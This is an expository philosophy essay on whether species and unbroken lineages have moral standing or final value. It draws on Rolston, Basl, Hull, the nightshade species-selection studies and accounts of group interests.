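# The Moral Standing of Species and of Biological Continuity

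## What moral standing, interests and species are

The debate over the moral standing of species is about whether a species matters morally in its own right, beyond the plants, animals or people that belong to it. It belongs mainly to environmental ethics, the branch of philosophy that deals with what people owe to the natural world. Biological continuity is the unbroken chain of reproduction that links earlier organisms to later ones, and a related question is whether breaking it would be a loss in itself. Both questions bear on humanity as well as on orchids and pandas, since some people now ask whether machines could replace humanity without a moral loss.

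Suppose a river is about to flood a meadow, and a warden has time to move either the last ten plants of a rare orchid or a hundred plants of a common daisy. Assume that plants feel nothing. Leaving the daisies would lose ten times as many plants, yet many people would save the orchids. Their reason might be practical, since a rare orchid could yield a drug or draw visitors. So suppose also that this orchid is drab and useless, and that nobody will ever come to see it. Anyone who still wants to save it seems to care about something besides the ten plants, most obviously the species.

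### Standing, interests and value

Something has moral standing, also called moral status or moral considerability, if it counts morally for its own sake, so that others can owe it something directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines the term so that a dog has moral standing if people have even a slight moral reason to spare it pain for its own sake, regardless of the effects on anyone else. DeGrazia and Millum, in *Moral Status*, give the contrasting example of a person who destroys a beautiful painting for no reason. That person may well wrong the people with a claim on the painting, but cannot wrong the painting itself.

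A duty *about* a thing is different from a duty *to* it, though the two are easily confused. Kant opposed cruelty to animals because it might lead people to mistreat one another. A rule with that basis protects dogs without giving them moral standing. Similarly, a law that protects orchids for the sake of future pharmacists does not affect whether orchids have moral standing.

An interest is a stake in how things go, and only something whose existence can go better or worse for it has one. A dog has an interest in avoiding a kick, but a car has no interest in avoiding rust, which is bad only for the driver. According to DeGrazia and Millum, X has moral standing if and only if X has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat X, and those obligations are based on X's interests. They argue that only sentient beings, those capable of pleasant or unpleasant experience, have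 interests, because things can go better or worse for an individual only from that individual's own point of view. On this view, plants and species have no interests and therefore no moral standing.

Many philosophers resist the step. John Basl, in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, separates psychological interests, which depend on a mind, from what he calls teleo interests, which a thing has because its organisation is goal-directed. A daisy that turns to the light and draws up water would have teleo interests. Defenders of this wider view often use the example of a cat with worms, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*. Worming is good for the cat even though it has no idea what worming is. But the example doesn't fully support their view, because a cat with worms may feel ill and a treated one may feel better, whereas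 a wilting daisy feels neither. The example does show that a thing can be good for someone who has no desire for it.

Value is a broader notion than interest. A thing has instrumental value when it helps bring about something else worth having, as a banknote does. It has final value when it is valuable for its own sake. Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, use the more common term "intrinsic value" for this. A thing can have both kinds of value, and it can have final value without having interests. Suppose a great painting is in a vault that nobody will ever open again. If its burning would still be a loss, the painting has final value, but the fire would not be bad *for the painting*, because the painting has no interests. Owe and colleagues allow that even abstractions such as diversity can have final value.

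DeGrazia and Millum doubt the closely related claim that sacred objects matter in themselves, because what people hold sacred varies so much between cultures. This is a fair worry about final value in general, but disagreement alone does not show that everyone is mistaken.

Many people believe that nature has final value. Owe and colleagues cite surveys in which 82% of adults in Ohio and 81% in the United States held that wildlife has intrinsic value. They also note that the Convention on Biological Diversity, ratified by every UN member state except the United States, opens by affirming the intrinsic value of biological diversity. Neither the surveys nor the Convention's opening is quite about species, because a respondent who values wildlife may be thinking of individual deer, and a world with an entirely different set of species could be just as diverse.

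### Who counts

The usual map of opinion has four positions on who or what has standing. They give the warden different advice.

The narrowest grants standing to human beings only. Passmore and Gewirth are among the philosophers who have built an environmental ethic on this basis, and it is less austere than it sounds, because Gewirth extends standing to people not yet born, who will need a habitable planet. The warden should then ask what the orchids could do for people now or later, and by assumption the answer is nothing. Critics object that on this view a camper who shoots a bear on a whim does no wrong to the bear. (Some of them call the preference for humans speciesism, meaning that it gives less weight to a being's interests because of its species.)

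Peter Singer extends standing to every being that can feel pleasure and pain. Tom Regan applies a more demanding test, which is whether a being is a "subject-of-a-life", with beliefs, desires, memory, emotions and a sense of its future. They also disagree about what standing entails. Singer asks moral agents to give interests equal consideration and then add them up, while Regan thinks each subject-of-a-life has rights that no sum of interests can override. These disagreements don't affect the meadow case, because orchids and daisies fail both tests, but they do matter for animals. If only conscious individuals matter, we owe the last surviving panda only what we owe a pet cat. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many environmental philosophers, including Holmes Rolston, reject this conclusion outright. Defenders of animals can correctly answer that healthy species and ecosystems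 are good for the animals that live in them, but this helps little with the last panda, whose species can no longer do much good for anyone.

On a wider view, every living organism has moral standing. Albert Schweitzer credited all living things with a "will to live", which seems to require a mind that most of them lack. Paul Taylor avoids this problem by describing each organism as a "teleological center of life" with a good of its own. That good is the full development of its biological powers, whether or not the organism is aware of it. The best-known support for the position is Robin Attfield's thought experiment, in which the last human being left after a catastrophe could chop down the last tree of its species. If no animals are left either, chopping it down would harm no conscious being, but many people still think it would be wrong.

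The case of the last human destroying the last tree of its kind is unclear evidence, because we could be objecting to the death of a living thing or to the loss of its species. To tell which, we can imagine the last human destroying a tree that has a million others like it. If someone's disapproval fades in this second case, they were objecting to the loss of the species in the first.

Taylor holds that all organisms have equal worth, so he cannot easily justify sending the warden to the ten orchids instead of the hundred daisies. Owe and colleagues report the objection that such equality ignores whether an organism is the last of its species or one of a million. Equal worth also forbids a gardener to pull up a weed for a prettier border, since the weed's interest is basic and the gardener's is not. Attfield and Gary Varner avoid this second problem by giving plants moral standing but much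 less significance than people. Their ranking alone gives no reason to choose the orchids, since daisies are plants too.

The widest position gives moral standing to wholes. Aldo Leopold's "land ethic", from the 1940s, extended standing to the whole community of soils, plants and animals, and judged actions by whether they tend to preserve that community's integrity, stability and beauty. Critics replied that a description of how land works does not establish that anyone ought to preserve it. J. Baird Callicott answered that Leopold based standing on moral sentiment, or how people feel about the land. This leaves open why people who feel nothing for the land should preserve it. Lawrence Johnson looked for a firmer basis and argued that a species, like a child, has a good that consists in the integrated working of its life processes. Rolston also thinks that species have interests analogous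 to those of organisms.

Holism of this sort favours the orchids, but it also seems to justify culling humans, since it puts the whole first and humans are the species doing most of the damage. Regan called this implication "environmental fascism". Callicott answers that people belong to several nested communities and that their ties to the human one are much tighter. But a racist could also appeal to tight ties. Still, this dispute is about how much weight wholes carry against individuals. A person could grant a species some small standing, enough to settle a choice between orchids and daisies, without endorsing a cull.

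The warden can also justify saving the orchids without holism about standing. On this view, the orchid species has final value, as the painting may, but nobody owes it anything.

### What a species is

Both of those answers assume that the orchid species exists as something we can value or owe something to. Biologists have offered over twenty definitions of "species", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*. Before Darwin, the standard view was that each species has an essence, a feature shared by all of its members and nothing else. Evolution makes such features very unlikely, because mutation can remove a trait from any descendant and separate species often come to share a trait, as primates and pandas share opposable thumbs. Four kinds of definition matter most for what follows.

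Darwin's criterion for species was form. Mallet, Seixas and Thawornwattana (2022), in *Species, Concepts of*, describe it as a test of gaps. Two groups are varieties of one species if a series of living intermediates connects them, and separate species if the intermediates have died out. But appearance can suggest too many species or too few. In some swallowtail butterflies, the females come in several patterns, each mimicking a different distasteful butterfly, and a crude test of form would split them into several species. Some fruit flies look identical but hardly ever mate with one another.

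Cases like these led biologists to define species by interbreeding. In Ernst Mayr's version, a species is a group of natural populations that breed among themselves and are reproductively isolated from other such groups. This definition handles the butterflies and the flies, but it doesn't apply to organisms that reproduce asexually, and asexual reproduction is the prevailing form on Earth, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ring species are also an awkward case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* (2002) describes them as populations that form a geographic ring in which neighbours can mate successfully but populations far apart on the ring cannot.

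Lineage definitions treat a species as a group of organisms with a common and unique ancestry. A lineage is a sequence of populations linked by ancestry and descent. Kevin de Queiroz has proposed that all rival definitions tacitly rest on the idea that species are separately evolving lineages, and that criteria such as form and interbreeding are only evidence of where one lineage stops and another starts. Lineage definitions apply to asexual organisms without difficulty, but they have trouble distinguishing species from genera and families, which are also lineages. To decide when one lineage has become two, biologists also tend to fall back on the same criteria that de Queiroz treats only as evidence.

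The newest approach identifies species by clusters of genotypes. For example, researchers might examine many independently inherited genetic markers in all the butterflies of a similar kind in one valley. Mallet and colleagues count one species if the genotypes form a single cluster, and two if they form two clusters with few individuals in between. If there are two species, few butterflies should carry one variant from each cluster at the same marker, and variants at separate markers should tend to occur together. The method works well in one place at one time, but the clusters blur into one another over continents and geological ages.

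That blurring leads Mallet and colleagues to suspect that the rank of species is a human convention, a cut-off biologists might agree on as they agreed on the metre. They note that lists of species sometimes grow because taxonomists have changed their definition, not because anyone has discovered a new organism. If every species has standing, changing the definition would create new holders of standing, which is hard to believe. A defender of species can reply that the convention covers only where to draw the line, and that the populations and their history exist whatever rank taxonomists give them. That reply seems right, but it shifts the moral weight from species to lineages, which come in every size.

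### Classes and historical individuals

Whichever definition of species one prefers, it is still disputed whether a species is a class or an individual. On the first view, a species is a class of similar organisms. Copper is a class in this sense because anything with the right atomic structure is copper, wherever and whenever it exists. On the second view, which Michael Ghiselin proposed in 1974 and David Hull developed in 1978, a species is an individual, meaning a single historical thing with a location, a beginning and an end. A mammal is an individual in this sense, and its parts must be connected for digestion and respiration to work.

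Hull argues from biology that species are individuals, not classes. Species are units of evolution, which means that a rare trait can become common in a species. Selection can do this only if parents pass the trait to their offspring. Inheritance requires a causal connection between each generation and the one before it, so a species that evolves by selection has to be continuous in space and time, which a class does not.

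If that is right, an organism is *part* of its species, as a cell is part of a body, and resemblance does not decide whether it belongs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a species to a family, since a boy's best friend may look just like him without being related to him. The name of a species becomes a proper name, and the TalkOrigins Archive's *Evolution and Philosophy* concludes that if all humans died next year, humans could never arise again. Creatures exactly like us might evolve elsewhere, but they would not be human. On this view, being human requires a place in the lineage, not reason, sociability or a moral sense.

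Not everyone accepts the argument. Philip Kitcher treats species as sets of organisms, some tied to one stretch of history and others defined by shared structure. The standard objection is that groups defined by structure alone, such as males or tree-nesters, cut across species, and taxonomists do not call them species. Richard Boyd's subtler class view treats a species as a cluster of traits that tend to occur together because of mechanisms such as interbreeding. A dog can lack a typical trait, such as having four legs, and still be a dog. But the mechanisms differ from place to place and change over time, and common descent seems to be what makes them all mechanisms of *one* species, as Hull argues. Rieppel, in *Species*, takes a middle position, treating each species as a particular whole and also as an instance of its own natural kind. Hull and Ghiselin's view fits better with how taxonomists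 work, and it is popular among philosophers and biologists.

Whether a species is a class or an individual matters morally because nothing can happen to a class. If every piece of copper on Earth were destroyed, copper as a kind would be no worse off, and the next piece to form would still be copper. Likewise, if an orchid species is a class, a flood that kills its last ten plants does not harm the species itself. An individual has a history that can continue or stop, so if the species is an individual, there is at least something for the flood to damage.

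Something can be damaged without being harmed. A mountain is an individual, and quarrying damages it, but few people think the mountain has an interest in staying intact. A species would need more than continuity to have interests, perhaps the kind of integration that an organism has. Some species are more integrated than others. Sexual organisms exchange genes within each generation, which binds their species together, whereas only a common ancestor connects the members of an asexual species.

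Three questions about the orchid are now separate:

- Does the species have interests, so that extinction would be bad for it? This requires a species-level interest, one that belongs to the species itself and does not reduce to the interests of its members. A class could not have one.
- Does the species have final value, so that extinction would be a loss even if it were bad for nobody? A class view leaves room for a yes, since someone can value there being orchids of this form. Exact copies with no orchid ancestors would then do as well as the originals.
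- Does unbroken descent matter in itself? Someone who turns down the copies seems to think so. But descent and species can also come apart the other way. Over a long enough time one species may change gradually into another, and then the old species is gone although no generation ever failed to reproduce.

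## Whether a species can have a good of its own

When a species dies out, its last members die, and people may lose something they valued. Holmes Rolston thinks the species itself is also a victim. He makes the best-known argument that people have duties directly to a species, and it depends on a claim about what happens when plants and animals reproduce.

### Rolston's argument

Rolston (1995), in *Duties to Endangered Species*, argues roughly as follows:

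1. A species is a real lineage, which biologists discover and do not make up.
2. It maintains a form of life over time, through the reproduction of its members.
3. Extinction ends that form of life as well as the lives of the last members.
4. Forms of life are, on the whole, good.
5. So people have a duty to a species not to drive it extinct, though stronger reasons can override the duty.

Rolston's main example is *Rhododendron chapmanii*, an endangered shrub of the southeastern United States that grows between dry pine forest and wet thickets. When one shrub dies, another grows up elsewhere in the pinewood. Such deaths don't harm the species, and Rolston thinks it needs them, since the turnover of shrubs is how it adapts to a new climate or new competitors. When the last shrub dies, nothing replaces it. Rolston calls this "superkilling". Unlike an ordinary killing, which ends a life of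 a few years and leaves others of the same kind untouched, it ends a lineage of many millennia and every way in which that lineage might have continued.

The example separates the good of the species from the good of its members, because a shrub gains nothing from its own death but the species seems to. A sceptic could answer that the gain goes to later shrubs, which suit the new climate better. But that answer doesn't cover extinction, which leaves no later shrubs to be better or worse off. If extinction is bad for anything beyond the last few plants, the species is the obvious candidate.

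Rolston's claim that species are real is fairly secure. He grants that botanists disagree about whether two rare mallows, one in Illinois and one in Virginia, are one species or two, but replies that mountains have fuzzy edges too. His claim that forms of life are good is harder to assess. He points to the richness of life on Earth and adds that all ethicists think *Homo sapiens* ought to exist, which overstates the agreement. He also accepts that people may override the duty to a species when it is a pest or causes disease.

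The problem is the claim that a species maintains itself. In Rolston's view, an organism resists death, and a species resists extinction by reproducing with variation. He calls this "one way to interpret reproduction". Another is that individual shrubs reproduce and their species continues only as a result.

### Natural and human-caused extinction

The duty Rolston proposes covers only the extinctions that people cause. He compares these to murder, and natural extinctions to death from natural causes. In a natural extinction, he argues, a species has become unfit for its habitat, and others take its place, often its own transformed descendants or its competitors. A human-caused extinction is usually not followed by new species, because it shuts down the processes that would have produced them. People also cause extinctions in greater numbers. Rolston puts the losses of animals in the United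 States since 1600 at 500 or more species, subspecies and varieties, and he estimates that about 10 would have died out naturally. He concludes that nobody has a duty to save a species from natural extinction, except perhaps for the sake of other people.

Rolston thinks we have no duty to prevent natural extinctions, which fits badly with the idea that extinction harms the species. Someone who dies of pneumonia loses as much as someone who dies of poison, and a doctor who could easily cure the pneumonia ought to do so. Likewise, if extinction is bad for *Rhododendron chapmanii*, it is just as bad when a windborne fungus causes it as when a logging firm causes it by clearing the pinewood, so we would have some reason to stop the fungus. Rolston could say that killing is worse than letting die, but that would only weaken the duty in the natural case, not remove it.

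His real reason seems to be that natural extinction is part of the process that makes species, and he does say that people ought to preserve this formative process, not form alone. The process may well be worth valuing, but it is distinct from any particular species and sometimes benefits when a species is lost.

### Whether a species needs a point of view

Rolston concedes that a species has no sentience, no self-awareness and no "organic individuality". Many philosophers conclude from this that a species has no good of its own. Feinberg, in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argues that humans and animals have rights but that rocks and whole species do not. Rolston could accept this, since he too thinks "rights" is the wrong word for what species have, but the two disagree about interests. Feinberg and other defenders of sentience-based ethics hold that only sentient beings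 have interests. They argue that a species has no point of view from which its extinction could be bad, so nobody can wrong it. Animal Ethics, an organisation that argues for respecting all sentient animals, makes the same objection and calls a species an abstract entity that cannot have experiences.

One objection is that a species cannot have a good of its own because it is abstract and has no experiences. It is doubtful that species are abstract. If a species is a single historical thing with a location and a beginning, as Hull and Ghiselin hold, it is no more abstract than a river. But a river has no experiences either, so the rest of the objection still applies. That part would also exclude oaks and daisies, which have no experiences. Anyone who believes that acid is bad for an oak already rejects the premise that only things with experiences can have a good, and needs some other reason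 for treating species differently from oaks.

Lawrence Johnson argues that a species is itself a living entity, a life process with morally significant interests of its own. Animal Ethics replies that living things grow, reproduce and respond to stimuli, which organisms do but species as wholes do not. It adds that being alive may not matter morally anyway.

The reply about growth and reproduction is too quick, because a species can spread over a continent, give rise to two new species and change as its climate changes. But many other things grow and multiply in an equally loose sense. A wildfire spreads, starts new fires and shifts with the wind, and hardly anyone thinks that it has interests. Johnson must therefore explain how a species differs from a wildfire. One possible difference is that living things have parts that are *for* something, as an oak's roots are for drawing up water.

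### Ends that come from selection

Many philosophers of biology now think that natural selection can make roots "for" drawing up water, although the word may suggest that somebody designed them. The idea goes back to Larry Wright, who proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there.

The standard example is the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals whose hearts pumped well survived and had offspring with similar hearts, so pumping explains why hearts exist today. Thumping doesn't, since a silent heart would have done just as well. The heart is therefore for pumping, not thumping. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, a review of John Basl's 2019 book of the same name, Dunnington reports that Basl uses this idea to show how a plant could have a welfare. Plants exist today because their ancestors survived and reproduced,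 so survival and reproduction are their ends.

Moosavi, in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*, sets out Basl's definitions for organisms that lack sentience. In slightly simpler words, they are:

- Something is good for an organism if and only if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and bad for it if and only if it frustrates one.
- An organism has an end E if and only if selection among individual organisms, in the population it descends from, was selection for E.

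On this account, frost is bad for a daisy even though the daisy feels nothing. The daisy's good is not arbitrary, because the plant's history determines it, and it does not depend on what anyone wants from daisies. Basl also argues that this good belongs to the daisy, because the ends belong to the daisy.

In *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, Basl accepts a strange consequence of relying so much on history. If someone throws gears over their shoulder and, by luck, they land in the exact arrangement of a clock, Basl says that the object isn't for telling the time. Similarly, an organism that popped into existence from nowhere would have no ends of this kind. If perfect copies of a rare orchid arose by chance, with no orchid ancestors, they would lack the interests that the originals had.

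To apply the account to species, we have to change the level of selection. A species has an end E if and only if selection among *species*, in the group it descends from, was selection for E. Such selection, which biologists call species selection, requires many species that differ in some trait, pass it on to their descendant species, and leave more or fewer descendant species because of it.

On the selection-based account, a species does not have a good of its own just because it lasts or because its members keep it going. *Rhododendron chapmanii* sets seed because shrubs that set more seed left more descendants than their neighbours did. The species continues as a result, but its continuing does not explain why the shrubs set seed. Its survival is a side effect, like the sound a heart makes as it pumps. Anyone who accepts this account has a reason to reject Rolston's interpretation of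 reproduction, unless selection has also acted on whole species.

Johnson replies to the objection that evolution works at a lower level than the species. He grants that selection acts on genotypes, but points out that those it favours can cooperate in larger entities, including species. Such cooperation certainly produced bodies. The genes in one oak mostly depend on the same acorns to reach the next generation, so what helps one gene usually helps the rest. The genes in two neighbouring oaks have no such common fate, and the oaks compete for light. Cooperation across a species is therefore likely to be much weaker than within an organism.

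According to Dunnington, Basl thinks that selection acts on some groups of organisms but rarely on whole species, and never on ecosystems. If so, few species have a welfare, and those that do may not be the ones conservationists care about.

### The evidence from nightshades

One of the best-studied candidates for species selection comes from the nightshade family, Solanaceae, which includes potatoes and tomatoes. Many nightshades are self-incompatible, meaning that a plant has male and female organs but rejects its own pollen. Lineages often lose this mechanism, and a plant that can fertilise itself has the immediate advantage of not needing a mate. There is strong evidence that no nightshade lineage has regained self-incompatibility after losing it. It is therefore puzzling that so many self-incompatible nightshades remain.

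Goldberg, Kohn and colleagues explained the puzzle by selection among species in *Species selection maintains self-incompatibility* (2010). They used a statistical model called BiSSE (binary-state speciation and extinction), which works from an evolutionary tree and a record of which living species have the trait. The model has separate rates of splitting and extinction for species with the trait and species without it. Each type's net diversification rate is its splitting rate minus its extinction rate. The model also includes the rate at which lineages change type, and researchers look for the set of rates that best explains the tree.

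Self-incompatibility can last despite repeated losses if the lineages that have it diversify fast enough. Let *a* be the net diversification rate of self-incompatible lineages, *b* that of self-compatible ones, and *q* the rate at which lineages lose self-incompatibility. Self-incompatible lineages then multiply at the rate *a* − *q*, while self-compatible lineages multiply at the rate *b* and also gain those that lose self-incompatibility. If *a* − *b* is greater than *q*, the ratio of self-compatible to self-incompatible lineages settles at *q* / (*a* − *b* − *q*). Otherwise the ratio grows without limit, and the self-incompatible share shrinks towards zero. With invented rates of *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.1 per million years, the ratio settles at 1, so half of the lineages would stay self-incompatible.

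Goldberg and colleagues found that self-incompatible nightshades diversify faster than self-compatible ones. *The Tree of Sex consortium*, a 2025 review, adds that self-compatible nightshades split into new species more often, but go extinct so much more often that their net diversification is lower. UC San Diego's *Nightshades' Mating Habits Strike Uneasy Evolutionary Balance* (2010) describes a conflict between levels, in which self-fertilisation benefits individuals in the short term while avoiding it benefits species in the long term. The selection-based account requires this kind of case. If only the advantage to individuals mattered, self-incompatibility should be disappearing.

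Goldberg later helped to show that the method can find links that don't exist. In *Model Inadequacy and Mistaken Inferences of Trait-Dependent Speciation*, Rabosky and Goldberg (2015) ran BiSSE on a tree of living whales, and it linked small bodies to faster speciation, with a *p*-value of 0.02. They then simulated 400 sets of traits that had no effect on speciation or extinction, letting each evolve at random along the branches of the same tree. More than 77% of these traits showed a significant link with speciation at the 5% level. On artificial trees of the same size, in which every lineage split at the same rate, the figure was exactly 5%, the rate expected by chance.

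LibreTexts' *Potential Pitfalls and How to Avoid Them*, a textbook chapter, explains why this happens. The researcher compares a model in which the trait affects the rates with one in which the rates are constant. On real trees, the rates vary for many reasons, so both models are wrong, but the one with the trait tends to fit better because it allows some variation. Even the length of a species' name can seem to affect the rates. Rabosky and Goldberg add that a single burst of speciation can produce a strong association, because BiSSE gives no extra weight to a trait that has accompanied such bursts repeatedly. They warn that many published links between traits and diversification may not be real.

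That warning applied to the nightshades, so Zenil-Ferguson, Burleigh and colleagues (2019) tested them again in *Interaction among ploidy, breeding system and lineage diversification*. The team, which again included Goldberg, had data on 651 of the family's roughly 3,000 species and fitted 29 models. Some models included a "hidden" factor, an unidentified trait that could affect the rates either alone or together with the breeding system. The team compared the models by their marginal log-likelihood, which measures fit and penalises needless complexity, and counted a lead of more than 10 points as strong evidence.

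A model with only the hidden factor scored 41 points better than one with only breeding system, and a model with both scored 20 points better still. The researchers also checked chromosome doubling, which destroys self-incompatibility in this family. Plants without doubled chromosomes seemed to diversify faster, but mainly because many of them are self-incompatible. Zenil-Ferguson and colleagues conclude that breeding system and some unidentified factor both matter. They also cite similar results from the primrose and evening primrose families, which make a fluke less likely.

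The 20-point lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because the combined model led only when it also allowed the hidden factor to change more easily in one direction than in the other. Without that allowance, it did 2.5 points worse than the model with the hidden factor alone. Some of the lead may therefore come from the allowance rather than from breeding system. In the leading model, the advantage of self-incompatible species also depended on the hidden state, and was large in one state but smaller in the other.

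It is also doubtful whether selection acted on species, since it is individual plants that reject pollen. According to *The Tree of Sex consortium*, it remains unclear how far genetic and demographic causes explain the higher extinction rate of self-compatible species. If self-fertilisation just gives each plant weaker offspring, a species would die out because its members did badly individually, and there would be little need to mention selection among species. If self-fertilisation instead leaves a whole population with too little genetic variety to adapt, the disadvantage belongs to the population.

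Species selection probably happened in the nightshades, though the case is less certain than it seemed in 2010. Basl was right to say "rarely" and not "never". But nobody can assume that a given orchid or rhododendron species has a history of species selection, and on the selection-based account a species without one has no ends.

### To persist, to split or to change

Suppose that a self-incompatible nightshade species does have an end because of its history. It is surprisingly hard to say what the end is.

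Species selection depends on both how long a species lasts and how many descendant species it leaves. Persistence is the natural candidate for a species' good, since a lower rate of extinction keeps the self-incompatible species ahead. But a species that lasted for a hundred million years without splitting would leave no descendant species, like a tree that lives for centuries and never sets seed.

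Perhaps, then, the end is to split, much as an organism's end is to reproduce. In that case, a motorway that divided a nightshade's range for long enough might be good for the species, which is not how conservationists usually think about motorways. On some definitions, a species also ceases to exist when it splits into two, so it would have an interest in something that ends it. This is odd but not absurd. The selection-based account already gives a salmon an interest in swimming upstream to spawn, and the journey usually kills it. (Some readers will take the salmon as a reason to doubt that these ends are a *good* at all.)

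Evolutionary change is the hardest case. If the pinewoods slowly dried out, the descendants of *Rhododendron chapmanii* might become a different species over several hundred thousand years. If the old species had an interest in keeping its form, this change would be as bad for it as being bulldozed. If its interest was in continuing its lineage, the change would do it no harm and might even save it.

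Rolston leans toward valuing the form of a species in some places and its lineage in others. He describes superkilling as the killing of a form, but he also admires how a species tracks its environment until it has become something else, which he treats as normal turnover. He dislikes relying on zoos and botanical gardens because they lock up a collection of individuals and cut them off from natural selection, a complaint that makes more sense if the lineage is what matters.

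The selection-based account also favours the lineage, because a species that cannot change is more likely to die out. But on that account, a gardener who kept the old form of the shrub unchanged for ever would be doing little for it, and many people who want to save species want to save exactly that form. An organism's ends can conflict too, as breeding shortens many animals' lives, but we can usually tell whether an oak is thriving. We would have to decide whether a species' end is to persist, split or change before we could say whether an event had helped or harmed it.

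### Corkscrews and the replies to Basl

Even if a species had a clear purpose, that might not be enough to give it a good of its own. People kept making corkscrews because corkscrews draw corks, so drawing corks explains why corkscrews exist, just as pumping blood explains why hearts exist. If a history of selection were enough to give something a welfare, corkscrews would have a welfare that rust could harm.

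Basl uses this to pose a dilemma for people who think every living thing has moral standing. If they reject the selection-based account, they lose what he considers the only workable explanation of how a plant can have a welfare. If they accept it and still think that whatever has a welfare has standing, they must extend standing to corkscrews. Basl himself denies that welfare is enough for standing. He thinks plants, corkscrews and certain groups of organisms all have a welfare but no standing. This is a severe result for species, because even the nightshades would have only the kind of interest a corkscrew has.

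Basl argues that such interests don't matter by imagining the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining artifacts. He expects us to agree that she may. Moosavi answers that the example doesn't show why she may. Her artifacts could have interests that don't matter, or they could have no interests at all. The second explanation seems more natural, and it would mean that something is wrong with the selection-based account.

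Gary Varner proposed repairing the account by counting only natural selection. This excludes corkscrews, but it also excludes some living things. Basl discusses the philosopher Sune Holm's example of Arto, an artificial organism built to sustain itself and reproduce. Arto surely has an interest in keeping its membrane working, although natural selection did not produce it. Varner's restriction may also include too much, because certain clay crystals copy themselves in ways that meet the conditions for natural selection. Nor would it show that most species have a good of their own, since that would still require a history of selection among species.

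Holm's proposal drops selection and bases interests on self-maintenance. The heart, for example, pumps blood that keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the heart alive. This account looks much more promising for species, because it doesn't require a species to compete with others. Rhododendrons make seeds, the seeds grow into rhododendrons, and the lineage keeps itself going. This is close to what Rolston had in mind.

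Candle flames and hurricanes also maintain themselves for a while, and Holm admits that they might have interests on his view. Defenders of the approach have added stricter conditions, such as requiring the system to produce distinct parts that contribute differently to the whole. An oak meets this condition, but a rhododendron species does not, since one shrub does much the same as another. Even under the stricter conditions, too many things may qualify as having interests. Justin Garson, a critic of the approach, gives the example of panic disorder, in which fear of further attacks makes a person more watchful, and avoiding the places where attacks happened prevents the person from learning that those places are safe. Each part helps to keep the disorder going, but nobody thinks that the disorder is doing well as a result.

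Moosavi thinks all such accounts fail because they try to derive a benefit from a purely causal story. She borrows an example from the philosopher Mark Bedau. A stick floats down a river, brushes against a rock and creates a backwash that pins it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays, but making a backwash is not the stick's purpose, and the stick gains nothing from it.

On Moosavi's preferred account, to say that something has a function is to assume that someone or something benefits from it. A car makes noise and carries people, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what people want from it. The heart's pumping benefits the animal. An oak's roots would have their function even if no person or animal had any use for oaks, so the beneficiary must be the oak. Corkscrews have no interests on this view, because their functions depend on people's interests.

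Moosavi expects the same reasoning to deal with species and ecosystems but does not work out the details. One clue is that biologists usually assign functions to the parts of organisms, such as a rhododendron's leaves, and not to whole organisms. If a species were a beneficiary, we might expect its members to have functions that serve it. Self-incompatibility could be an exception, since selection among species may have preserved it. But we could conclude that the species benefits from it only if we already thought that species can benefit from things. Moosavi accepts that the account cannot independently establish which things have interests. The account also depends on a view of functions that many philosophers of biology reject because it brings value into science.

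Dunnington also suggests that a religious believer could hold that a thing has a welfare only if God selected it for some purpose, and that God selected species. This view doesn't imply that corkscrews have a welfare, and it doesn't depend on species selection. But it will persuade only people who share the belief, and they would still need to know what God intended for each species.

Dunnington also suggests that moral status might rest on something besides welfare. Much of what Rolston says fits this suggestion better than it fits his claim that species have a welfare of their own. He asks whether *Rhododendron chapmanii* is "a good kind", and he describes the shrub as an achievement, the solution to an ecological problem after millions of years of struggle. An achievement can be worth keeping even if nothing is good or bad for it, as a great painting can. We would then have a reason to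 save the last ten orchids in the flooded meadow without first deciding whether their species has an interest in persisting, splitting or changing. But this would be a reason to protect something valuable, whereas Rolston wanted a duty *to* the species.

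## Whether group interests extend to species

People often speak of groups as having interests, as when a nation claims a right to govern itself. If a group of people can have an interest that cannot be reduced to its members' separate interests, perhaps a species can too, even if selection has not given it ends of its own. A group's interest might be the sum of its members' interests, an interest that people have only as members, or the interest of an organised body that makes decisions.

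To compare these accounts, suppose that 2,000 people in a mountain valley speak a language found nowhere else. Each of them would earn more by switching to the national language, and the government plans to close the only school that teaches in the valley's language. Does the community have an interest in keeping the school open?

### The sum of members' interests

On the simplest account, a group's interests are the sum of what is good for each speaker. This account fits what the philosopher Peter French calls an aggregate, such as the people standing at a bus stop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights*, French thinks any rights we give to an aggregate divide among its members with nothing left over.

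Closing the school would raise everyone's earnings, but the sum of interests may still favour keeping it open, because people have interests besides money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each speaker would gain 3 points by switching and lose 5 if the language died out. If everyone switches, each speaker ends up 2 points worse off, and the community loses 4,000 points in total. Yet each speaker still has a reason to switch, because doing so gains them 3 points and hardly affects whether the language survives. Adding up interests can therefore justify protecting a language that every speaker has a reason to abandon.

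If the loss were only 2 points each, however, the community would gain 2,000 points by assimilating. On the sum account, the community itself would then have no further interest that the closure could harm.

### Interests people have as members

Adding up individual interests works well for clean air, which one person can enjoy whether or not others do. By contrast, the legal philosopher Denise Réaume calls languages, friendships and team games "participatory" goods, because nobody can enjoy them unless others do too. A speaker's interest in a language is therefore an interest in something that only a group can have.

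Joseph Raz has the most influential account of rights based on such interests. In his view, someone has a right when an aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for others to have a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his three conditions for a collective right, which in simpler words are:

- The interests of human beings justify placing someone under a duty.
- Individuals have these interests through belonging to a group. What they have a stake in is a public good, and they have a right to it because it benefits them as members. (A public good is one that is open to every member and that no member uses up.)
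- No single member's interest would be enough to justify the duty.

The valley's speakers could meet all three conditions. One person's attachment to the language would not oblige the government to run a school, but the attachments of 2,000 people together might. The speakers would hold the right jointly, rather than the community holding it as a separate entity. Raz also thinks the number of people involved affects the weight of a collective right, so his account still involves some adding up of individual interests.

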